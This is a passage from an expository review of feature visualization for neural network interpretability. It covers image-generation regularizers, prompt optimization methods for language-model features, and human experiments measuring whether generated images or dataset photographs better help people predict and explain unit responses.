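Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged all these methods on a spectrum, with unconstrained ascent at one end and dataset search at the other.

| Constraint | Images the search can return | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any grid of pixel values | Noise that never occurs in photographs |
| Frequency penalty | Mostly smooth images | Weakened edges and textures |
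| Random transformations | Images that still activate the unit after small movements | Patterns that remain unlike any photograph |
| Learned prior | Images that the prior considers realistic | Details that come from the prior |
| Dataset search | Photographs in the dataset | Things that only accompany the cause |

Further down the table, the images become more realistic but are more likely to include misleading correlations. The right amount of constraint depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch needs an image that can show one without the other, but studying how the unit behaves in practice requires images it might actually receive. Every setting affects the image, so a generated image is always evidence about the unit and the regularizer together.

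### Diversity

A single generated image may show only one of a unit's facets. Running the search again from new random pixels may not help, because different starts often lead to similar images, as Erhan's group found. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried sorting the training images into groups and starting the search from the average of each group, with limited success.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For each image they calculated a Gram matrix $G$, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places:

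$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} A_{x,y,i} \, A_{x,y,j}$$

$A_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x, y)$. Because the matrix adds up all positions, moving a pattern to another part of the image makes little difference to it. The diversity term compares the matrices of every two images $a$ and $b$, written out as lists of numbers $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

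Each fraction is 1 if two images activate the same combinations of channels in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no combinations in common. Four images make 12 ordered pairs, so $C$ is −12 when the images are all alike in this sense and 0 when no two have a combination in common. The search maximizes $C$ along with the activations.

For one unit in mixed4a, this produced four different curved patterns where the ordinary search had produced one. For a unit in mixed5a, it produced several kinds of ball. It also showed that a unit that had seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads was mostly responding to fur.

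The diversity term can also create differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noticed that unrelated details such as eyes sometimes appeared, and that the images didn't separate soccer balls cleanly from golf or tennis balls. They checked the new images against dataset examples.

### Choosing among restarts

Researchers often run the search several times and must then choose which image to show. Bladon and Bent's study gives a reason to be careful about the obvious choice, the image with the highest activation.

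TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the human brain's surface would respond to a video, as measured by fMRI. Bladon and Bent treated seven brain regions as units. For each region, they optimized a still gray image to maximize the region's average predicted activation minus the average over the rest of the brain surface. They also lightly penalized the sizes of the waves that make up the image. They used five restarts of 3,000 steps each for every region.

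Several of the results matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for the first four visual areas grew larger in scale and more organized from one area to the next. Images for a region that responds to motion had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. All five restarts for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, produced images with features such as eyes, noses and jaws. But the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image after looking at several restarts.

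This evidence is fairly weak because it rests on the researchers' own visual judgment of one region, and because they replaced one of the five face images in their figure with the clearest face the method had ever produced. A comparison between gray and color images supports the same point. The gray image had a predicted activation of 0.339 and the color version 0.343, yet the color version had a layer of high-frequency texture over the face. A photograph of a real face scored 0.080. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a generated image can score much higher than a natural one without looking more natural.

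A researcher who chooses by eye and expects a face will tend to pick the image that looks most like one. That may be harmless for a brain region that neuroscientists have studied for decades, but for an unfamiliar unit it could make a guess look like evidence. Researchers can avoid choosing by showing the image from every restart with its activation.

### Vision transformers and other newer networks

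Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In a common model called ViT-B/16 the list has 768 numbers in most places. One position in the list, taken across all patches, plays the same role as a channel in a convolutional network. The objective adds up its values:

$$a_i(x) = \sum_p A_{p,i}(x)$$

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximized this sum with a penalty on total variation. At each step they also shifted the image, changed its colors at random and added random noise to every pixel. Units in the feed-forward layer of each ViT-B/16 block, which temporarily expands the list to 3,072 numbers, gave recognizable pictures. Units in the keys, queries and values, which control how patches exchange information, gave high-frequency patterns that looked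 much the same in early and late layers. They suggest that these shorter lists represent many concepts with too few numbers, though they did not test this directly.

They also placed real photographs beside the generated images. One unit's image looked like gravel, and the photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road. The unit was active on the patches of road and inactive on the lizard, which confirmed the interpretation that the generated image suggested.

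The 2017 recipe doesn't always work well on newer networks. When Fel and colleagues used it to generate images for the output classes of a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs, and adding more transformations did not help. The same happened with ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, so the problem isn't limited to transformers. Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in real photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes another method, EnergyDPS, on the grounds that hand-made regularizers may introduce biases.

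Zhu and Cangelosi had more success in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They applied a Fourier search with random transformations to ResNet50V2, ViT-B/16 and two other networks, using 1,000 steps per image. For example, the "ladybug" images from all four networks had red and black spots, though the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, while Fel's group measured frequencies, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An image can have recognizable spots and still contain too much fine detail.

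### Text

Gradient ascent is harder to apply to language models because text is discrete. The method makes small changes to its input, which is possible with pixel values but not with tokens. Researchers have instead tried it on the list of numbers into which a language model converts each token. But the resulting numbers usually match no real token, and replacing them with those of the nearest token can greatly reduce the unit's activation.

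Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, kept the text as tokens throughout and used gradients only to suggest replacements. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends an earlier one called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers had developed to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training. EPO maximizes

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

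where $f(t)$ is the activation for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The second term is a fluency penalty: the less predictable the text, the lower the score.

In the main experiments, the search started with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it used the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for each position. It then made 32 variants of each prompt with one token replaced, ran them all through the model, and kept the best prompt for each value of $\lambda$. Because the search often got stuck, every 30 rounds it discarded all but one prompt and continued from that one. After 300 rounds, this gave a range of prompts, from fluent ones with modest activations to gibberish with high activations.

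Even so, the starting point mattered a great deal. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, the neuron responded almost entirely to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A researcher whose only run peaked at 2.4 could therefore have missed what the neuron mainly responds to.

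The successful runs produced inputs that a dataset search would probably have missed, including the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "example f.ie." These inputs suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several related phrases. At a typical level of fluency, the generated prompts for this neuron produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

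Much of this advantage can come from unnatural text. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that matched random directions in the model's activations. Generated prompts easily beat the best of 100 million dataset tokens when any text was allowed, but the dataset examples were slightly better when the researchers kept only reasonably fluent prompts.

Later results for sparse autoencoder features have been more favorable. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 features from two families of open language models. EPO prompts activated about 95 percent of the features more strongly than the top dataset examples did, even with a limit on how unpredictable the text could be. That limit was looser than the one for random directions, which may partly explain the better results. Some prompts also corrected existing interpretations. The top examples for one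 feature mostly named recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

The newer method *ADAPT* addresses the problem of getting stuck. It first builds several groups of prompts by adding likely tokens, then improves each group separately so that prompts that succeed early don't replace all the others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, its prompts reached higher activations than GCG's for 70 percent of the features and higher than EPO's for 79 percent. GCG also beat EPO for 63 percent of the features. Graham and colleagues had found that EPO beat GCG for 92 percent, but they counted only text within their fluency limit, which excluded most of GCG's output. The comparison in *ADAPT* ignored fluency and gave GCG six separate attempts.

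Fluent prompts may not be much easier to interpret. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, who developed *ADAPT*, asked three raters to judge how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern that each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations were usually rated clearer (correlation 0.645). This differs from the result for TRIBE v2, possibly because many text searches fail completely and a low activation identifies the failures, whereas all five searches for the face region found something face-like. The raters had already seen a description of each feature and its top dataset examples, so they were judging whether a prompt fit a known pattern, which is easier than working out the pattern from the prompt alone.

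## Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

Regularizers make generated images look cleaner, but viewers may still learn little about the unit from them. Borowski and colleagues tested how much people learn in a 2020 experiment, in which participants predicted which of two new photographs would activate a unit more strongly. They included dataset examples as a simple baseline, and were surprised when participants did better with these than with generated images.

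### The two-choice task

In a typical trial, a participant saw two query photographs in the middle of the screen and nine reference images on each side. The images on the right activated the unit strongly, and those on the left activated it least. One query photograph came from the top of the unit's ranking and the other from the bottom, and the participant had to pick the one from the top. Participants answered by clicking a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) beside their choice. They had no time limit and saw the correct answer after responding, so they could learn from trial to trial.

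People can predict which photograph a unit prefers without knowing what a unit is. For participants from outside the field, Borowski and colleagues described the strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a computer program. On their project website, they explain that the task amounts to judging which query photograph is more similar to the images on the right.

All the units were channels of InceptionV1. The researchers generated images using the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert with its original settings, and added its diversity term when a trial used nine images. They made the least activating images the same way, but minimized the activation instead of maximizing it.

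Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. It covered 45 units, of which 36 were chosen at random and nine were hand-picked because they seemed easy to interpret. Each participant completed 45 trials with photographs as references, 45 with generated images and 45 with no references. The trials without references tested whether people could guess the answer from the query photographs alone, which might be possible if, for example, busy photographs tended to activate most units more.

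The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks. It used 80 randomly chosen units, 60 of which were not in the first experiment. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without an equal number of least activating images.

The researchers checked that participants were paying attention by adding trials in which one query photograph was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second.

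### More accurate, faster and more confident with photographs

Participants were more accurate with photographs in both experiments:

| Experiment | Reference images in each trial | Correct with photographs | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine most and nine least activating | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second | Nine most and nine least activating | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second | One most activating | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

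Each margin is two standard errors of the average across participants. Without reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so both kinds of reference image were informative.

In the first experiment, people gave about 41 correct answers out of 45 with photographs (92 percent) and about 37 with generated images (82 percent), so they made more than twice as many mistakes with generated images. In the second experiment, with the same arrangement of images, they made about three times as many. Borowski and colleagues do not explain why accuracy with generated images fell from 82 to 72 percent. The second experiment had no hand-picked units, and participants had fewer trials to get used to each arrangement, but accuracy with photographs hardly changed. It is therefore clearer that people do better with photographs than how much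 better they do.

When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with generated images, and much more likely to say they were very confident. A few said the generated images were exhausting to interpret, and four found their gut feeling about these images more reliable than longer thought.

In a separate task, participants saw generated images and strongly activating photographs for the same unit, and rated how intuitive the generated images were as an explanation of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was close to neutral, and individual ratings of the same unit varied widely. Participants in the second experiment rated three units again at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one of them.

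### Differences between participants and units

In the second experiment, people who knew convolutional networks did about as well as those who didn't (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. With only 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for experts. A large one is unlikely, so later studies could recruit participants online.

Hand-picked units were only slightly easier to predict than random ones. The difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or for generated images (p = 0.18), but it was small and significant when the two were tested together (p = 0.035). Researchers had worried that published generated images looked informative only because someone had chosen the best units. Selection doesn't seem to matter much for this task, but the comparison included only nine hand-picked units.

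Photographs were more helpful in most layers and in all four kinds of branch within InceptionV1's modules, though not for every unit. For one channel in mixed4d, four of ten participants were right with generated images and nine were right with photographs. These numbers were reversed for a channel in mixed5b. Ten answers per unit are too few to say much about either channel, but in both cases the less helpful reference images were very varied, and Borowski and colleagues suspect that participants couldn't tell what the images had in common.

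The easiest units to predict responded to clear object parts or shapes, such as round rather than angular things. Units that responded to small details such as eyes could be harder, because a participant might notice something else that the images shared. Generated images did not work especially well in early layers, where units respond to simple patterns, although the researchers had expected them to. One channel in mixed3a seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was obvious in the photographs, but the lines in the generated images seemed to run in random directions. The researchers suggest that the diversity term and settings they had not adjusted for each layer may have caused this.

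### One image or many

Going from one strongly activating image to nine of each kind raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for photographs and by 8 for generated images. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that photographs contain more irrelevant content. A single photograph of a dog on a beach doesn't show whether the unit responds to the dog, the sand or the sea, but nine photographs of dogs in different places make it fairly clear that it responds to the dog. Generated images have less irrelevant content, so a viewer would gain less from seeing more of them.

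Participants were more accurate with one photograph (73 percent) than with one generated image (64 percent, though the paper's abstract gives 65). On the reasoning above, generated images should have done best in this comparison, because a single photograph is so ambiguous.

Three participants in the first experiment mentioned that the least activating images were important to their decisions. Some used them to rule out an answer. If one query photograph clearly belonged with the least activating images, the other had to be correct, even if the participant had no idea what the unit responded to.

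### Did photographs have an unfair advantage?

One objection is that the query images were also photographs. They came from the same dataset as the reference photographs, and the strongly activating query always ranked between 91st and 110th of 50,000 images by activation, just below most of the references. Participants who saw reference photographs only had to match similar images, while those who saw generated images had to work out what a strange pattern would look like in a real scene.

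Borowski and colleagues gave two replies. First, they had originally chosen photographs as queries because people mostly care about natural images. Second, supporters of generated images had presented their freedom from natural images as an advantage because, they said, it captures more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the extra precision should have helped participants predict the unit's responses to photographs, but it didn't help enough to make up for the generated images' unfamiliar appearance.

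This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that participants understood what caused the response. If a bird detector's reference photographs all show birds on branches, the query photograph probably will too, so participants can match both the bird and the branch, whereas a generated image that shows only feathers gives them one clue. Participants can therefore do better on the task by using the correlations that generated images are meant to remove.

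The two kinds of reference images also differed in how strongly they activated the units. The generated images almost always produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did, putting the unit in a state that no photograph in the dataset would. When the researchers stopped the search early, once the activation matched that of the photographs, the resulting images had low contrast and hardly showed anything recognizable. Equal activations are therefore unlikely to have closed the gap, although the researchers judged these images by eye and did not test them on participants.

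### Nine networks instead of one

The 2020 results all came from InceptionV1. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, mainly to find out whether bigger networks and bigger training sets make units easier to understand. They chose nine image classifiers:

- InceptionV1, the smallest, with 6.8 million weights
- ResNet-50, and a version with wider layers
- DenseNet-201, which is much deeper
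- ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network and the largest, with 89 million weights
- ViT-B, a vision transformer
- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 400 million captioned images
- a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes that are designed to fool it

Participants, who were workers on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, did the same task as before, always with the nine most activating and nine least activating reference images. For each network and each kind of picture, the researchers recruited people until 63 had passed the checks. Each of the 63 completed 40 trials, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 randomly chosen units.

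The checks excluded people who missed more than one of five obvious trials, finished too quickly, took too long, or nearly always chose the photograph in the same position. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 passed every check. The researchers published all the answers, including the rejected ones, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI).

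Generating images for so many networks was harder because the standard settings suited InceptionV1 but often not the others. Fixed settings would have made some networks look worse than they were, so the researchers tuned the process for each unit. They ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and stopped it when progress slowed. They also looked for the strongest diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph did. Each batch took two to 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

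They did not generate images for the two vision transformers because their usual method produced nothing coherent and they objected to the method Ghiasi and colleagues had used. They thought the random noise in that method was so strong that it amounted to a random search for images that activate the unit. When they reduced or removed the noise, the images became unintelligible.

Participants were more accurate with photographs than with generated images for all seven networks tested with both. With photographs, average accuracy was around 80 percent for all nine networks, including 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the ordinary vision transformer. With generated images, the averages were clearly lower, and a chart the researchers published the following year shows none much above 75 percent.

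Generated images for robust networks tend to contain less noise, so the robust ResNet-50 was a particularly good test of whether noise explains why generated images do worse than photographs. Participants did substantially better with generated images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one, and better than with those from any other network except InceptionV1. But photographs were still far more helpful, so noise can't be the whole reason.

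Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy with photographs than with generated images. For nearly every network, participants who were very confident with photographs were right more often than those who were not. With generated images, this was true for at most two networks. Someone who feels sure about what a generated image shows may therefore be no more likely to predict the unit's behavior correctly than someone who is unsure.

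The study's main question was whether larger networks and datasets make units easier to understand, and the results showed that they did not. No network did better than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. With photographs, most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant.

### When the query photographs are less extreme

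These scores come from the easiest version of the task, with the most extreme query photographs. In the harder version, with queries from the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with generated images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test generated images at the 95th and 85th percentiles, because the scores were already so low.

Someone who has studied nine generated images for a unit may therefore be unable to recognize a photograph that the unit responds to strongly by any ordinary standard. People who study photographs instead do better, but still not well. In the researchers' later chart, their average accuracy is as low as around 60 percent, depending on the difficulty.

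A unit with nine clear top photographs may be easy to predict at the extremes but hard to predict over the rest of its range. Almost every unit became harder to predict as the queries became less extreme, and how much harder it became had little to do with how easy it had been at first. Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but those 63 alone showed the same rapid decline in predictability.

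### An automated version of the task

Testing people is expensive. The nine-network study cost about $12,000 in payments and fees, and testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares images, and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

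The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which other researchers had trained to agree with human judgments. For each query photograph $q$, it calculates the average similarity to a set $E$ of $K$ reference images:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

Here $f(q, e)$ is the similarity of two images according to DreamSim. Let $E^+$ be the most activating reference images and $E^-$ the least activating ones, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating query photographs. The program compares how much more each query resembles $E^+$ than $E^-$:

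$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It then converts the difference between the two queries into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the prediction approaches certainty as the difference in similarity grows. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different images.

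Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.45 to the most activating images and 0.30 to the least activating ones, while the wrong photograph has 0.32 and 0.40. Then $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.15, $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.08, and the difference is 0.23. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.66, and many published scores are much higher. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead, which in this example gives $\sigma(1.44)$, or about 0.81.

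The researchers chose $\alpha$ using 5 percent of the units in the IMI dataset, so that the scores would cover about the same range as human accuracy. The correlation between the scores and human accuracy was 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for individual units. Human accuracy for each unit is uncertain because it comes from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. Two older similarity measures did nearly as well for whole networks but worse for individual units, at about 0.5 and 0.7.

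The researchers also tested the score on units that no participant had seen. In both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People were most accurate on the high-scoring units and least accurate on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between. The correlation between the score and human accuracy was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than a match with existing data, because the researchers made their predictions before they collected the answers.

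The score also helps to explain how people do the task. The program measures only how alike photographs look and has no access to the network, yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the data allow. This shows that the task requires little more than judging overall resemblance, though it doesn't prove that people do it that way. It also gives some support to the objection about matching like with like, since photographs naturally resemble other photographs.

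Units can be predictable even before training. An untrained ResNet-50 had an average score well above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that early training produces simple detectors for colors and shapes, which later give way to more complex ones.

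### What the score found in 835 networks

Because the researchers did not have to pay participants, they could score more than 70 million units in 835 image classifiers. They estimated that testing people on that many units would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score for a network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5).

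InceptionV1, the network behind much of the earlier evidence, had the highest average score, so its units are unusually easy to predict. In the networks with the most varied scores, many units scored only slightly above chance, and such units seem to account for most of the difference between networks.

The researchers also scored features from sparse autoencoders. In one layer of InceptionV1, the features scored about the same as the original units, which already averaged 0.91. In one layer of ResNet-50, where the original units averaged 0.85, the features scored up to 0.92. Sparse autoencoders may therefore help most where the original units are hard to predict, but this was a first test on two layers.

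Nearly all of these scores use photographs as reference images, so they don't add to the comparison with generated images. The researchers also ran a smaller test with generated images, using the same settings, and the averages for whole networks again correlated closely with human accuracy (0.95). Researchers could therefore use the program to compare the two kinds of image for far more units than people could test.

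### Finding the answer by elimination

Some of Borowski's participants had picked the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do with this strategy. They took trials from the nine-network study and replaced the most activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000, but kept the least activating images. The mid-ranked images contain little or no information about what activates the unit.

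Accuracy was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials with 62 participants, and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials with 46 participants. Both results are significantly above the 50 percent expected by chance if people needed to know what the unit responds to.

This means 50 percent is too low a baseline, and the right baseline differs between networks. ResNet-50 scored 83 percent in the 2023 study and the vision transformer 80 percent. Colin and colleagues calculate that the transformer is 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 only 23, which reverses their order. Comparisons between networks are therefore less reliable than they seemed, especially since most of the differences were already small.

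Elimination could also have distorted the comparison between photographs and generated images. The least activating images were photographs in one condition and generated images in the other, and it may be easier to rule out a query photograph by comparing it with photographs. Some of the advantage of photographs could therefore come from the least activating images rather than the most activating ones. But not all of it can, because participants in Borowski's second experiment were still more accurate with photographs in trials that had no least activating images.

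### Newer methods for generating images

The direct comparisons, from 2020 and 2023, both used the 2017 recipe or a modified version of it. Newer methods such as MACO and EnergyDPS might produce more helpful images, but two 2026 studies that showed people such images did not compare them with photographs.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks that participants couldn't answer by elimination. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a sparse autoencoder feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The researchers analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people. But every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and maps of the active regions together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped.

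*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compares only methods of generating images. For each of 100 features, four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made each set. EnergyDPS had the highest ratings, ahead of MACO and DiffExplainer. But the raters did not have to predict anything, and in the 2023 study people's confidence in what they saw in generated images poorly predicted whether they were right.

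## Whether the pictures show what causes a response

People can often succeed at the prediction task by matching photographs that look alike, so a fair test of generated images also has to include questions about what causes a response.

### The case for generated images

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they generate images, even though searching a dataset is easier, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." In their examples, the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly shared an obvious subject, but the generated images suggested that the neuron responded to only one aspect of it.

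As in the three-pixel example, the search for an image that activates a bird detector favors adding a branch only if the branch itself raises the activation. But even if a regularizer or learned prior adds nothing misleading, the image may show the causes in a form that people can't recognize.

Critics of interpretability research have asked why anyone needs generated images, since researchers who make them usually check them against photographs from the dataset. If researchers use the photographs to judge whether an interpretation is right, the photographs might be enough by themselves. People also predicted responses better with photographs (92 percent correct) than with generated images (82 percent) in Borowski's first experiment.

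The usual reply is that the two kinds of picture work together. For example, nine photographs of birds on branches allow several interpretations of what a unit responds to, a generated image of feathers points to one of them, and more photographs can then support it or rule it out. If so, generated images have to add something to the photographs but don't have to be better than them. A critic can accept that this is possible but object that the evidence for it consists of selected examples and the researchers' own visual judgment, rather than results from a task that people could fail.

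### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a task in 2021. They thank reviewers and commenters on the 2020 prediction study, including Olah, for prompting it.

Participants chose which of two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square, activated a unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so participants had to work out which part of it the unit responds to and check whether that part was still visible, rather than compare overall appearance.

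Each square was 90 pixels wide, about 40 percent of the image's width, and covered 16 percent of its area. It had the average color of the pixels it hid. The researchers calculated the unit's activation with the square in every possible position, then used the positions that gave the lowest and highest activations. Suppose a photograph of a dog on grass gives a unit an activation of 10. Covering the dog's head reduces it to 3, and covering a patch of grass reduces it to 9.8. The correct answer is then the copy with the grass covered.

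The researchers compared five groups, which differed in the reference images they saw:

- nine generated images, made with the 2017 method and its diversity term
- nine photographs that strongly activated the unit
- five such photographs and four generated images
- nine such photographs, blurred except for one square region
- no reference images

Each blurred photograph had one sharp region, which the researchers chose because it kept the unit's activation highest. These images therefore showed directly which part of the photograph mattered most for the activation.

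The experiment covered 18 units of InceptionV1, two chosen at random from each of its nine modules. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 323 people took part, and the researchers kept recruiting until 50 people in each group had passed checks on attention and effort. Participants in the groups with reference images had to answer all four practice trials in a set correctly before starting.

### Every kind of picture helped about equally

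| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed images or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

The margins are two standard errors, and guessing would give 50 percent. (The paper's main text gives 67 percent for generated images and its abstract gives 68.) The group without reference images did significantly worse than the other four, which did not differ significantly from one another. With 18 trials per person, 60 percent is about 11 correct answers and 68 percent is about 12, so people who saw nine pictures of any kind got roughly one more answer right.

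As a check on their online participants, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2020 prediction experiment with 260 people from the same website. Those who saw photographs were right 84 percent of the time, and those who saw generated images 65 percent. Photographs had no lead in the occlusion task, where people compared two copies of the same scene instead of two different scenes. This fits the suspicion that much of the advantage of photographs in the prediction task comes from matching similar scenes. But generated images had no clear lead in the occlusion task either, as they should have if they isolated causes in a way that people could use.

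The mixed group provides the most direct evidence on whether the two kinds of picture work better together. The researchers thought it might do best because it had both the precision of generated images and the familiarity of photographs, but it did no better than the other groups. This counts against the idea but doesn't refute it. The generated images replaced four of the nine photographs instead of being added to them. Participants also spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial, whereas a researcher may spend much longer forming an idea from one kind of picture and checking it against the other. The margins of error were several points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

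The result for blurred photographs is more surprising. The blurring showed participants where to look in every reference photograph, which ordinary photographs are supposed not to do. If the main difficulty were separating the bird from the branch, blurring the branch should have helped. Participants may instead have had trouble working out what the nine sharp regions had in common, or finding the same thing in a new photograph.

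Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did all the trials in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

### Simple rules that need no reference images

Participants without reference images scored 60 percent, so the photographs themselves contain clues. The researchers measured how often simple rules gave the right answer. One rule is to assume that the unit responds to the main object in the photograph and choose the copy that hides less of it. Three of the researchers applied this rule by hand, guessing at random where they saw no clear main object, and were right 63 percent of the time on average. Another rule, choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer region, such as a patch of sky, was also right 63 percent of the time.

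A person who studied nine generated images was therefore only about 5 points more accurate than someone who ignored the unit and kept the main object visible. The rule's accuracy rose to 70 percent when the researchers combined their three sets of judgments about the main object by majority vote. But pooling judgments tends to improve them, so the average of 63 percent is the fairer comparison with individual participants.

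Participants also seem to have relied on such clues when they had reference images. The researchers compared people's choices trial by trial using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The averages were at most 0.40. The simple rule that best matched people's choices was to keep visible whatever a viewer would be most likely to look at. Participants who saw generated images agreed relatively little with each other, possibly because the images were unfamiliar and each person noticed something different in them.

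Performance varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. It depended more on the unit than on which pictures the participant had seen. One unit in mixed5a appeared to respond to a yellow and black pattern that was easy to see in both the reference images and the photographs, and people did well on it with every kind of picture. They did worse than chance on one unit in mixed3b, and close to chance or a little above it on most units.

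### What a square can't test

The squares were large and had a fixed shape, which limited how precise an understanding the experiment could detect. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, the square that reduces its response most covers the eye and much of the head. A participant who believes the unit responds to the whole head will choose the same copy as one who correctly believes it responds to the eye. Supporters value generated images for revealing such distinctions, but many of the trials probably couldn't detect them.

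Squares are also a poor test for units that respond to textures. A channel's activation is an average over the whole image, so if fur fills the photograph, a square hides about the same amount of fur in any position. The two copies then have similar activations, and people have no obvious way to choose between them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the copies differed more in activation, and that this difference varied widely between photographs.

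A square hides part of the photograph, but it also adds four straight edges and a flat color, which some units respond to. The researchers checked whether the squares made the photographs too strange for the network. The network's five most likely classes for the covered and uncovered photographs overlapped in 97.8 percent of cases. This suggests that the network as a whole still handled the photographs normally, but an individual unit could have responded to the square.

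Other changes to a photograph could be more informative than covering part of it with a square. A researcher could repaint the branch but not the bird, cover the exact shape of an eye, or paste a beak into a photograph that has none. The square can show only that a unit's response depends on a region in one photograph. Pasting in a beak would show whether the beak is enough to activate the unit elsewhere. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend trying more complex changes, more units and other networks.

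The experiment may therefore have been too coarse to detect a real advantage, but it shows that any such advantage is too small to help people predict the effect of a large change.

### Newer ways of generating images

The 2021 result could also reflect a weakness of the 2017 method. Its images are often hard to recognize, especially when made from newer networks, and clearer images might better reveal what causes a response. Three newer methods try to keep images closer to real photographs. Fel and colleagues introduced MACO in 2023. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) copies statistics from real photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses EnergyDPS, a method that relies on a model of natural images.

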